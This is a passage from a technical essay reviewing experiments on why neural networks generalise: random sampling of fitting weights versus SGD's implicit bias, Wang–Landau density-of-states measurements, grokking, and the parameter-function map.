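Within the bins, sampled and trained networks had very similar test accuracy on both datasets, and on MNIST the sampled networks were much better than linear models. Networks in lower-loss bins did better on new images, even though every network classified all its training images correctly. Wider networks also did better. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone allows neural networks to generalise when there is little data.

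The bins change what the experiment tests, however. Claim (a) concerns all the settings that fit, or all those below some loss threshold. A comparison within bins tests whether the networks that SGD finds are better than others with the same normalised loss. It could show no advantage even if SGD had a strong and useful bias, provided that the bias consisted of reaching the low-loss bins more often. Minimising the raw loss doesn't explain such a preference, because rescaling can lower the raw loss just as well. A tendency to reach low normalised losses would therefore be an implicit bias, and sorting by loss removes it from the comparison.

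Guessing takes too long with more images and more classes, so Chiang and colleagues also used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best setting found so far. Both found solutions that generalised about as well as SGD's, but neither samples solutions at random, so the results don't measure volume. Most of the searches can end in a region with a tiny share of the volume if the loss slopes down towards it from all sides.

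### What each extra image costs

If a randomly drawn network labelled each of 32 images as if by coin toss, an average of one draw in 2³², or 4.3 billion, would fit them all. Finding 100 such networks would take about 430 billion draws.

Real networks behave differently from coin tosses, and we can work out by how much. Let p_n be the probability that a random network fits the first n training images. To fit n + 1 images, it must fit the first n and then get one more right, so

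p_(n+1) = p_n × P(correct on the next image | correct on the first n).

If the next image comes from the same source as the test images, the last factor is on average the test accuracy of the networks that Guess and Check returns after n images. Sampling therefore takes fewer draws when these networks generalise better. If sampled networks get 80% of new images right, going from 16 to 32 images multiplies the number of draws by about 1/0.8¹⁶, or 36, compared with 2¹⁶, or 65,536, if they guessed by coin toss.

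With very few training images, random networks can be less likely than coin tosses to fit them all. Many random networks put every image in the same class, so they can never fit a training set that contains both classes.

The number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of training images. Even if sampled networks had 95% test accuracy at every stage, fitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 10^1,114 draws. Guess and Check is therefore useless as a training method at ordinary scales, even where the volume hypothesis is true. The number of classes also matters, as Pakman and colleagues note. With ten classes, random labelling would fit 30 images only once in 10^30 tries.

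### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the outcome depended on SGD's starting weights. In their main test, the training set had eight images each of the digits 0 and 7, and the test set had all 2,008 MNIST test images of these digits. With each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the 16 training images. SGD made 60 passes through the data in batches of two, with a constant step size and without image augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

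| Method and prior | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check, weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, same starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

With the original starting weights, SGD and random sampling performed almost equally well. Kaiming initialisation, the standard alternative, makes a layer's starting weights smaller when each unit in it has more inputs. It cut SGD's error rate from 16.4% to 3.7%. Drawing the starting weights uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 also improved SGD considerably. Sampled networks had similar test accuracy whichever prior their weights were drawn from.

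The explanation is that an image has almost no influence on training once g is large, because the slope of the logistic loss with respect to g has size 1/(1 + e^g). If a LeNet with large weights has g = 20 on some training image, the slope there is about two billionths. LeNet has five layers of weights, so without bias terms, shrinking every weight to a fifth of its size divides g by 5⁵ = 3,125. This reduces g to 0.0064 and raises the slope to almost a half.

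The gradient for each weight is this slope multiplied by the rate at which g changes with that weight. That rate is 5⁴ = 625 times as large in the network with large weights, because it is multiplied by the weights of the other four layers. Even so, the gradient is nearly 400,000 times as large in the network with small weights. SGD therefore keeps changing that network after it has fitted the image, while the network with large weights hardly changes.

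Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradient during training. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the gradient collapsed as soon as the network fitted its training images. The boundary between the classes then stayed close to some of those images. The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers describes gradient descent long after the training error has reached zero, but here training had effectively stopped before any similar process could get far.

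The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because the method uses only the network's classifications. In a network without bias terms, shrinking the weights in every layer changes the size of the outputs but not their order. A draw that fits the training data at one scale would therefore also fit at another, with the same test accuracy.

The original experiment therefore compared random networks with networks whose training had stopped soon after they first fit the data. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern for the digits 3 and 5, for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (bird and ship, deer and truck), and for training sets of 4 and 32 images. When Peleg and Hein repeated the original set-up, SGD had almost no advantage even without bins, unlike in Chiang and colleagues' description. Different training settings may explain this discrepancy.

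SGD from a good start may do better only because it reaches lower losses, and random networks with equally low losses might do as well. Peleg and Hein could not test this directly for fully trained networks, because the two groups had such different normalised losses. They also compared the groups after SGD had made a single pass through the data from a standard start, when its losses were similar to those of sampled networks. At these loss levels, SGD's networks already had higher test accuracy than sampled networks in the same loss bin.

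### Two normalisations and opposite answers about width

Chiang and colleagues had also concluded that wider networks contain a larger volume of good solutions, because the wider networks they sampled had better test accuracy than narrower ones in the same bin. Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on how one normalises the loss.

A useful measure would reflect the geometric margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point at which the network changes its answer. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes. If z is the nearest point on the boundary, then g(z) = 0 and

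|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L × (distance from x to z),

so the distance is at least |g(x)|/L. Rescaling a layer multiplies g and L by the same factor, and the ratio stays the same.

L is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Peleg and Hein used the steepest slope of g at any of the training or test images. This slope can be smaller than the true L, so the ratio is an estimate of the margin and no longer a guaranteed lower bound. They replaced g with this ratio in the loss and called the result the Lipschitz-normalised loss.

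The original normalisation amounts to dividing g by the product of the sizes of the layers. This also removes the effect of rescaling, and the product is an upper limit on how fast each output can change, but that limit can be far too high. For example, a layer that passes on each of its 4 inputs unchanged has four weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its size is √4 = 2. The same kind of layer with 100 inputs has size 10. In a network of three such layers, the normalisation divides g by 2³ = 8 if each layer has 4 inputs and by 10³ = 1,000 if each has 100, although neither network changes its input.

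Wide networks can therefore have high weight-normalised losses simply because they are wide. A wide network may need a larger geometric margin to fall in the same bin as a narrow one, and networks with larger margins tended to do better on the test. That alone could make width look helpful. Some bins also contained no networks of certain widths.

For 0 and 7 with 16 training images, the answer for sampled networks changed with the method of comparison:

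| Comparison between widths | Test accuracy of sampled networks as width grows |
|---|---|
| Same bin of weight-normalised loss | Rises |
| Same bin of Lipschitz-normalised loss | Falls |
| All fitting networks, no bins | Stays about the same |

Peleg and Hein consider their own normalisation more accurate, but they based their main conclusions on the average over all fitting networks, which needs no normalisation. This average is also closer to claim (a), because a network drawn at random from those that fit can come from any bin.

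### Width helps SGD and depth hurts both methods

Peleg and Hein also changed the size of the network to see whether random draws and SGD would improve or worsen together, or whether only SGD would respond. A shared change would point to the architecture.

To vary the width, they scaled LeNet down from 43,746 weights to 269 on MNIST and from 61,326 to 409 on CIFAR-10. Even the smallest versions could fit any labelling of the training sets, which had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training set size, they used each method to collect 100 networks that fit the data, and averaged the results over four choices of training images.

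Networks trained with SGD improved with width in every case. Sampled networks performed about the same at every width, apart from a slight improvement at the narrow end for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Extra width also gave SGD's networks much larger geometric margins, but increased those of sampled networks only slightly. So the benefit of width at these data sizes comes from SGD, and a theory that relies only on the volume of fitting solutions can't explain it. But sampled networks did not get worse with over 100 times as many weights, so the unneeded weights did no harm in themselves.

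The probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed the same as width increased. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that the pool of fitting networks doesn't change with width. This result adds less evidence than it seems to, because the probability of fitting is roughly the product of the test accuracies at all smaller training sizes. Networks with the same accuracy at every training size must therefore have about the same chance of fitting, whatever their width.

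The narrow networks could generalise better than they did when SGD trained them on few images. After training on 400 images, the narrowest LeNet still fitted all its training data and had much better test accuracy than after training on fewer. Those weights also fit a smaller set taken from the 400 images, but SGD does not find them when it trains on only the smaller set. Peleg and Hein ask whether another optimiser could find such solutions, which might make such wide networks unnecessary.

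To test the effect of depth, they started with a LeNet of five layers and 4,753 weights and removed the largest remaining layer three times, which left two layers and 198 weights. Sampled networks did worse the deeper they were. Networks trained with SGD also did worse with depth on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5 or classifying CIFAR-10 images, but stayed about the same on easy ones, such as telling 0 from 7. Deeper networks had smaller geometric margins under both methods, and were less likely to fit the training set when their weights were drawn at random.

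Since depth harms both methods similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. The deeper networks also had more weights, but this is unlikely to be the cause, because widening the networks added far more weights and did no harm. In this case the volume of solutions does help to predict how trained networks perform, as it should if the hypothesis is right.

Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks often do better when there is plenty of data, and they suspect that the same is true of sampled networks, but testing this would have taken too many draws. A theorem on matrix factorisation, a much simpler model, gives the opposite result for depth. They did run a check with 128 images of 0 and 7, and found the same trends for width and depth. Coin tossing would have needed about 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws for each fit at that size, so random LeNets must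 be far better than coin tosses at telling these digits apart.

### Starting SGD from a sampled solution

Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train networks that Guess and Check had already found. They started with 500 LeNets that fitted the 16 images of 0 and 7, with weights drawn from the standard Kaiming distribution. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. The final networks had much the same losses and test accuracies as those that SGD produced from an ordinary start.

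This is strong evidence against claim (c) on this task. Guess and Check samples fitting solutions in proportion to their volume. If SGD did too, training the sampled networks further might change each one but should not change the average. Instead, SGD consistently moved away from typical solutions and towards better ones.

A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that zero training error is too loose a standard. SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fitted every image, so perhaps we should compare its networks with random ones that have equally large margins. If those also reached 95%, volume would still predict what SGD finds, once we knew the size of SGD's margin. The comparison after one pass of training counts against this, but only at the higher losses where sampled networks are common. At the losses that fully trained networks reach, sampled networks are too rare for a fair test.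 The supporter would also be conceding a good deal, because the tendency to reach large margins would still come from SGD.

Chiang and colleagues had themselves seen signs that typical solutions have small margins. On one slide, they compare two decision boundaries and give the first over 10,000 times the volume of the second. They then suggest that architecture may be why image networks are easy to fool with tiny changes to an image.

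### How much of the original claim survives

Random sampling does produce networks that generalise. In distinguishing 0 from 7, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy, networks sampled to fit 16 examples averaged about 83% on new images and well-trained ones 96%. Sampling therefore achieves about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance. At least under these priors, the result also conflicts with Soudry and colleagues' view that most solutions generalise badly, since a network with 83% accuracy has learned a good deal about the task.

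The stronger claim, that random solutions do as well as trained ones, fails on these tasks. Sampled networks made more than four times as many errors as properly trained networks on 0 against 7. Compared with trained networks, most of the volume of fitting solutions is not good enough, and Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions SGD finds occupy only a small part of it. If generalising meant reaching 80% accuracy instead, many of the sampled networks would pass.

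All of this evidence comes from two-class problems, and almost all of it from training sets of 32 images or fewer. With so few examples, very different classifiers can fit the data, so the optimiser's bias can make a large difference. More data could rule out enough poor classifiers that even a typical fit generalises well. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Deep lifts* for tasks that a smaller network can explain. Pakman and colleagues, working with up to 600 images, find that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

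## Measuring volume at each level of test accuracy

Guess and Check wastes almost all its computation because it draws each random network from scratch and rejects even one that gets 599 of 600 training images right. Physicists face a similar problem when they estimate how many arrangements of a system have a very unusual energy, and they solved it with random walks that build on near misses. The same walks can estimate the volume of solutions that fit training sets far too large for guessing.

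### The density of states

The density of states, g(A, Q), is the volume of the weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each of the N weights is either +1 or −1, as in Pakman and colleagues' networks, g(A, Q) is the number of these settings, and its sum over all pairs (A, Q) is 2^N.

Let A be the number of training images that a network gets right, out of D. The fitting solutions are those with A = D, and a fitting solution drawn at random has test accuracy Q with probability

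P(Q | A = D) = g(D, Q) / Σ g(D, Q′),

where the sum runs over all test accuracies Q′. To test claim (a) by the comparative standard, one finds the test accuracy at which g(D, Q) peaks and compares it with what gradient descent reaches. The peak is a good summary because g varies so steeply. If solutions with 70% test accuracy outnumber those with 80% by a factor of 10²⁰, a random draw will in practice never give 80%. Any constant factor in g cancels, so we only need to know how many times larger g is at one accuracy than at another.

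Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume the entropy, and say a system in a typical state is in equilibrium. Several papers on this subject therefore use the terms "high-entropy" and "equilibrium" for networks that are typical at a given training loss.

Even a small network has too many weight settings to count one by one. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that a network with only 100 two-valued weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings. Visiting them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. Random sampling doesn't require visiting every setting, but it finds only the common kinds.

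### The Wang–Landau algorithm

In 2001, Wang and Landau published a way round this problem in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*. Suppose that a million settings share a pair of accuracies X, and that only one setting has the pair Y. A walk that visits all settings equally often spends a million times as long at X as at Y. If it instead visits each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the number of settings with the same pair of accuracies, it visits each setting at X a millionth as often as the one at Y, and so divides its time equally between the two pairs.

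We don't know g in advance, so the algorithm has to learn it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a visit counter for each pair to zero, and choose an update factor f, usually e ≈ 2.718.
2. Propose a small change to the network, such as flipping a few randomly chosen weights.
3. Calculate the accuracies of the changed network, and accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), where g(old) and g(new) are the current estimates for the pairs before and after the change.
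4. Multiply the estimate for the pair that the walk now occupies by f, and add one to that pair's counter. Do this even after a rejection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counters are roughly equal, for example until the lowest is above 80% of the average.
6. Reset the counters, replace f with √f, and continue the walk. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Step 4 pushes the walk away from pairs it has visited often. If the walk has spent 14 more steps at X than at Y, the estimate for X has grown by an extra factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. The walk then accepts every proposal to move from X to Y, but only one in 1.2 million proposals to move back. While it stays at Y, the estimate for Y grows, so a proposal to return to X becomes more likely to be accepted. The estimates settle when they differ by the true factor of a million, because moves in the two directions balance only at that ratio.

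f has to shrink because each visit at the start changes an estimate by a factor of 2.7, and the estimates can't be more precise than that. In their longer paper, *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, Wang and Landau state that the accuracy of the result is proportional to log f. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f reached 2⁻¹⁷, so that each visit changed an estimate by less than 0.001%.

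Plain sampling has to find a fitting solution in a single draw, but the walk can approach one gradually, because a network that fits 595 of 600 images may be only a few flips away from one that fits 596. Suppose networks become ten times rarer with each additional image they fit. Plain sampling then needs 100,000 times as many draws to find a network that fits all 600 as to find one that fits 595. From 595, the walk has to climb only five levels, and the weighting by 1/g stops it from returning to the easier ones.

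The saving over Guess and Check is very large at the training-set sizes that Pakman and colleagues studied. Even if the test accuracy of sampled networks stayed at 75%, going from 300 to 600 training images would multiply the number of draws Guess and Check needs by about 10³⁷.

The walk uses the test labels, which is legitimate for a measurement but would be cheating in a training method. We can use g to undo the weighting, because it records how strongly the weighting favoured each test accuracy.

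### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to a toy problem with 40 training points, 20 on each arm of a spiral. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. Zhang limited each weight to a fixed range around zero, which keeps the total volume finite, and calculated the average test accuracy of all weight settings with a given training loss. These averages were between 83% and 87%, while networks trained with Adam to the same loss scored between 71% and 78%. Adding layers raised the average, but widening them lowered it. Zhang found this counter-intuitive and left it for later work.

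Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to real data and larger networks. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in April 2026. Changing one weight at a time becomes too slow in a large network, since each change requires a complete run of the network over the data. They therefore used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of atoms, with the weights as the atoms' coordinates. If S is the current estimate of the entropy and c_i is one of the weights, the weights move according to

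d²c_i/dt² = −∂S/∂c_i,

plus friction and random kicks that keep the temperature steady. All the weights accelerate together towards combinations of training loss and test accuracy that have a lower estimated volume. The equation needs derivatives, but test accuracy changes in jumps, so they used a smoothed version. After the early part of each run, it differed from the true accuracy by less than 1.5%.

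For most tasks they compared typical networks with SGD at the same training loss, after tuning SGD's learning rate and batch size:

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class spiral | 40 points | 116 in the smallest network | Much higher accuracy |
| House prices | 730 houses | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 250 images | 362 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
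| CIFAR-10, deer or frog | 2,500 images | 43,604 | Higher accuracy |
| Electrical property of polymers | About 450 polymers | 38,501 | Slightly lower or equal test loss |

In the polymer task, only the final layers varied. They sat on top of a language model that others had already trained on about five million chemical formulas.

The MNIST figures are for a training loss of about 0.04. To check them, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary molecular dynamics at a low temperature, without the Wang–Landau weighting. The test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%. It also rose when they looked only at moments when the training loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, so falling loss can't have been the whole reason.

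These results support claim (a), even by the comparative standard, and count against claim (c) in an unexpected way. SGD again found untypical networks, but these were worse than typical ones, whereas those it found in Peleg and Hein's experiments with random guessing were better.

The advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks grew wider. Yang and colleagues tested this on the task of predicting a number from a point's position in the plane, with 250 training points and two hidden layers of 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 units each. The narrowest network had 1,051 weights and the widest just over a million. They used Adam for this task because SGD did much worse. The advantage was gone at width 1,000. On house prices it had almost disappeared at 100 units, and on the polymers at 50.

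The loss of this advantage is consistent with the volume hypothesis, because the comparative standard requires only that typical networks do as well as trained ones. But the trend also fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD and not random sampling. It also raises the possibility that gradient training works badly in very small networks, such as one with 362 weights for ten kinds of digit, which could explain why typical networks do better there.

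Yang and colleagues also held their typical networks to a stricter standard than Guess and Check does. On MNIST, the typical network's test accuracy began to rise when the training loss fell to about 0.37 and levelled off at about 0.02. A loss of 0.37 on an image means the network gives the correct label a probability of 69%, and a loss of 0.02 means 98%. Because the weights were confined to a fixed range, only networks with large margins could reach such low losses. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply to Peleg and Hein by asking for a comparison at equally large margins, and this experiment comes closer to that.

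Even at equal loss, networks can differ in the scale of their weights. The sampled networks' weights were limited in size, and a trained network whose weights can grow larger can reach the same loss with smaller margins. This difference might explain some of the sampled networks' advantage. Experiments on grokking give some idea of how much weight scale can matter.

### Grokking as a slow approach to the typical solution

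In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the long delay in grokking. They measured the density of states for a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on arithmetic modulo 67. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers x and y formed the training set.

With the rules x + y and x² + y, typical networks with low training loss did well on unseen pairs. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, reached a low loss while their test accuracy was still poor, and only much later did their accuracy rise towards that of typical networks. With a third rule, x³ + xy² + y, neither trained nor typical networks generalised. Some networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they were too rare to affect the typical result. Whether good solutions fill a large volume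 therefore depends on how well the rule suits the network.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare grokking to glass formation. A liquid that cools quickly can get stuck in a disordered state before its molecules have time to arrange themselves, and then relax very slowly. Similarly, they suggest, gradient training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck among untypical solutions that have memorised the data. A rival account had described grokking as a phase transition like the freezing of water, where the system must cross a barrier of rare intermediate states. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no dip in volume between memorising and generalising networks at low training loss. This is evidence against a barrier, though there could still be one that training loss and test accuracy don't capture.

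They then fixed the overall size of the weights at 30 for both sampled and trained networks. Grokking largely disappeared, and most of the gap closed, leaving the trained networks only slightly worse than the typical ones. Zhang, Shang and colleagues see this as support for the comparison with glass, since a liquid that cools slowly never gets stuck. But it also means that typical networks had only a small advantage once both groups had weights of the same size.

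The same group built an optimiser, WanD, from a version of the walk that uses only the training loss. A network trained with WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, as one trained with AdamW did, but with almost none of AdamW's delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The size of the network's weights rose to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for a good solution to this task. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the point where the network generalises.

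These measurements seem to contradict Fan and colleagues, who found that a network's basin shrank as it grokked. Both results can be correct, because Fan and colleagues measured single basins, whereas g includes all solutions with a given loss and test accuracy, across all basins. The two groups also used different moduli, training sets and ways of estimating volume, which might explain the discrepancy instead.

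Typical and trained networks can differ even when both score 100% on the test. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) took one typical network and one trained with AdamW, both with perfect test accuracy on x + y modulo 67, and trained them further on the original data plus 500 examples of random noise. Once both had memorised the noise, the typical network still scored about 95% on unseen sums, while the trained one had fallen to about 75%. When the added examples instead followed x + y modulo 37, the typical network scored about 100% and the trained one about 97%. They repeated the further training ten times but started from only one network of each kind, so the results can't show how much such networks vary. The results do show that matching test accuracy is weak evidence for claim (c), because a trained network can match a typical one's score while being in a quite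 different part of weight space.

### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why random guessing and molecular dynamics had given opposite answers. They noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and said that Yang and colleagues had used large samples. If typical solutions improve relative to trained ones as the training set grows, both groups could be right. To test this, Pakman and colleagues measured the density of states with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among ten classes.

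The base network had one convolutional layer with six filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units, for a total of 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. A wider version had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel, each on its own graphics processor and confined to its own range of test accuracies. Neighbouring ranges overlapped, and neighbouring walks periodically tried to exchange networks, a technique called replica exchange. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, four walks covered test accuracies from 62.0% to 65.9%, 64.0% to 67.9%, 66.0% to 69.9% and 68.0% to 71.9%. Each walk gave log g up to an unknown constant, so they shifted the curves up or down to agree where the ranges overlapped. The walks flipped three to nine weights at a time and stayed among networks that misclassified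 at most five training images.

For the trained networks, they used Adam with either full batches or mini-batches. The table gives the test accuracies for the base network at all three sizes, and for the other two networks at 600 images. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the typical network's error rate divided by that of the full-batch network.

| Dataset and network | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training | Ratio of error rates |
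|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, base | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, base | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 600 | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 600 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 |
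| Fashion-MNIST, base | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 600 | 65.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 600 | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 1.6 |

With 30 training images, the typical network that fit them had a test accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below that of the trained networks. For the base network on MNIST, more data narrowed the gap with full-batch training from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5.

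The wider network's typical solution was usually one to two and a half points better than the base network's, though the two were equal on Fashion-MNIST with 300 images. Peleg and Hein had found that width had no effect on sampled networks, and Zhang had found a negative effect. Extra depth helped in some cases and hurt in others. Pakman and colleagues attributed these disagreements to the particular networks and datasets.

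### Why the density curves sharpen

The peak of g(D, Q) became narrower as the training set grew, for every network and both datasets. Near its maximum at Q*, the logarithm of the density is approximately

log g(D, Q) ≈ log g(D, Q*) − ½κ(Q − Q*)²,

where κ is the curvature. This makes the distribution of test accuracies a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√κ, so four times the curvature means half the spread.

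A simple argument shows why extra data should have this effect. A network with test accuracy Q classifies a new training image correctly with a probability of about Q. Adding n images therefore multiplies the volume at Q by about Qⁿ, which adds n log Q to its logarithm. This term has a curvature of n/Q², which grows in proportion to n. It also moves the peak towards higher accuracy.

Sharpening makes the typical solution more predictable, which fits the idea that the volume of fitting solutions concentrates on a smaller range of functions as data accumulate. But it doesn't bring typical and trained networks closer in test accuracy. If a peak at 75% narrows, networks at 88.5% become harder to find by random sampling, relative to typical ones. The walks covered only about ten points of test accuracy around the peak, so for the base network with 600 MNIST images they didn't reach the level of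 full-batch training. Gradient descent is clearly not sampling solutions in proportion to their volume, whatever the volume at that level is.

### Whether the amount of data reconciles the results

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. Their results mostly support this when the gap is measured in percentage points. For all three networks and both datasets, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, whichever training method we compare with. From 300 to 600 images, however, the gap grew in four of the twelve comparisons.

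A gap in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both methods approach the same maximum accuracy. If typical networks always made twice as many errors as trained ones, error rates of 60% and 30% would become 20% and 10% with enough data. The gap would fall from 30 points to 10, even though the trained networks still made half as many errors as the typical ones.

The ratio of error rates avoids this problem, but its trend depends on the dataset and the baseline. With full-batch training as the baseline, the ratio rises between 30 and 600 images for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network, it goes from about 1.7 to 2.2 on MNIST and from about 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST. With mini-batch training as the baseline, the ratio for the base network on MNIST falls from about 1.6 to 1.4, because mini-batch training did worse than full-batch training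 at 600 images.

Other ways of comparing the accuracies favour the hypothesis more. On MNIST, with 30 images, the typical base network achieved 38% of full-batch training's improvement over guessing. With 600 images, it achieved 83%. So most of what trained networks learn from 600 images is also present in a typical fit, and the architecture must be responsible for that part. But for each network and dataset, the typical fit to 600 images did worse than training on 300 with either method, so even twice as many images did not make up for the remaining difference. Claim (a) fails by the comparative standard at every size that Pakman and colleagues tested.

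A more serious difficulty with their explanation for the earlier disagreement is that Yang and colleagues did not generally use large samples. Their MNIST experiment had 250 training images, fewer than two of the three sizes that Pakman and colleagues tested on the same dataset. Typical networks beat SGD by eight points there, whereas with 300 images Pakman and colleagues found them between eight and seventeen points behind full-batch training. The spiral task had 40 data points, close to Peleg and Hein's largest set, and typical networks did better there too. The amount of data can't by itself explain opposite results at nearly the same sample size.

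The number of weights per training example might explain more of the differences between the results, but not all of them. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had about 1.4 weights per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' networks had over 120 even when trained on 600 images. A large surplus of weights may favour gradient training, which would explain both the MNIST results and the effect of width. However, the transformer in the grokking experiments had roughly 96 weights per training example, and its typical solutions still did better than those found by gradient training.

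The results may also differ because the experiments used different standards for fitting the training set. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, considered all networks that classify the training set correctly, while Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss. Both experiments that required only correct classification found that trained networks generalised better than typical ones. The experiments that compared networks at low loss mostly found that typical networks did as well or better. One could test this explanation by measuring the density of states as a function of training loss in Pakman and colleagues' networks. If typical networks with a low enough loss generalised as well as trained ones, the advantage of gradient descent on this task would come mainly from reaching low losses.

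### What binary weights and the training baseline leave open

Binary weights make the volume easy to define, because the number of settings is finite and nobody can change it by rescaling a layer. But they also make the networks unusual. With continuous weights, an input that doesn't matter can have a weight close to zero, so that it has almost no effect. In Pakman and colleagues' networks every weight is +1 or −1, so each hidden unit has to give equal strength to all 1,176 of its inputs, including those from the blank edges of the image. A typical network might do better or worse if its weights came from the Gaussian distributions used to initialise ordinary training. Pakman and colleagues present their study as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of modern large-scale training.

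Gradient descent can't change a binary weight by a small amount, so training a network with binary weights needs a workaround. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous version of each weight, uses only its sign when the network runs, and applies the gradient to the continuous version. The gap in their results is therefore between random sampling and BinaryConnect, which has its own biases.

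The baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Pakman and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. Full-batch training beat mini-batch training in 16 of their 18 comparisons, although on larger tasks mini-batches usually do at least as well without special tuning. The mini-batch results also varied between runs, with a spread of 8 points for the base network on 300 MNIST images and 10 points for the deeper network on 30 images. Better training would widen the gap, perhaps by different amounts at different data sizes, so the trend is less certain than the existence of a gap.

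The estimates for typical networks are also uncertain. Pakman and colleagues give no error bars for their accuracies for typical networks, and they illustrate the variation between runs for only one case, with four repeats of the deeper network with 30 MNIST images. A flat histogram shows that a walk has visited every level of accuracy equally often, but not that it has reached every part of weight space at each level. The walks had to stay among networks that got nearly all the training images right, so they could have missed groups of solutions reachable only through worse networks. Replica exchange reduces this risk within the range the walks cover, but can't remove it.

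Computing time limits the size of problem the method can handle. Each proposed flip requires running the network on the whole training set and 10,000 test images. For the wider network with 600 MNIST training images, each walk took almost 970 million steps and 645 hours, or nearly four weeks. The full MNIST training set has 100 times as many images.

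## Which functions random weights compute

Random networks that fit a training set do far better than chance on new images because of how the architecture maps weights to functions. Researchers can study this mapping without training data by drawing random weights and recording which functions the networks compute.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. Many settings lead to the same function. If w is a setting drawn from the prior over weights and M(w) is its function, the prior probability of a function f is

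P(f) = P(M(w) = f),

which is the total volume of the settings that compute f.

A single unit with two inputs is small enough to work out in full. The inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is positive and 0 otherwise. A reader commenting on the essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated the volumes of OR, AND and the function that always outputs 1, with x, y and z uniform on a cube centred on zero. The same integration gives the volumes of the unit's other functions.

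| Function | Share of the cube |
|---|---|
| Always 1, always 0 | 13/48 each |
| OR and its negation | 2/48 each |
| AND and its negation | 1/48 each |
| Eight others, such as "a" or "a and not b" | 2/48 each |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1) and its negation | 0 |

The two constant functions together fill more than half of the cube. A clearly positive z is enough to make the output always 1 for most values of x and y. AND is more restrictive because z must be negative, and x and y must each be too small to outweigh it alone but large enough to do so together.

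The volumes also depend on the coding of the inputs. If a and b were −1 or 1, AND and OR would have equal volumes, because flipping the sign of z would turn one into the other.

In larger networks, redundant weights have a similar effect. In the ten-weight example, a function that needs the first k weights to take particular values has probability 2^−k, and someone who knows the network could describe it by listing those k values. Functions with shorter descriptions therefore fill exponentially more volume. Singular learning theory makes a related calculation for continuous weights.

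### Seven binary inputs

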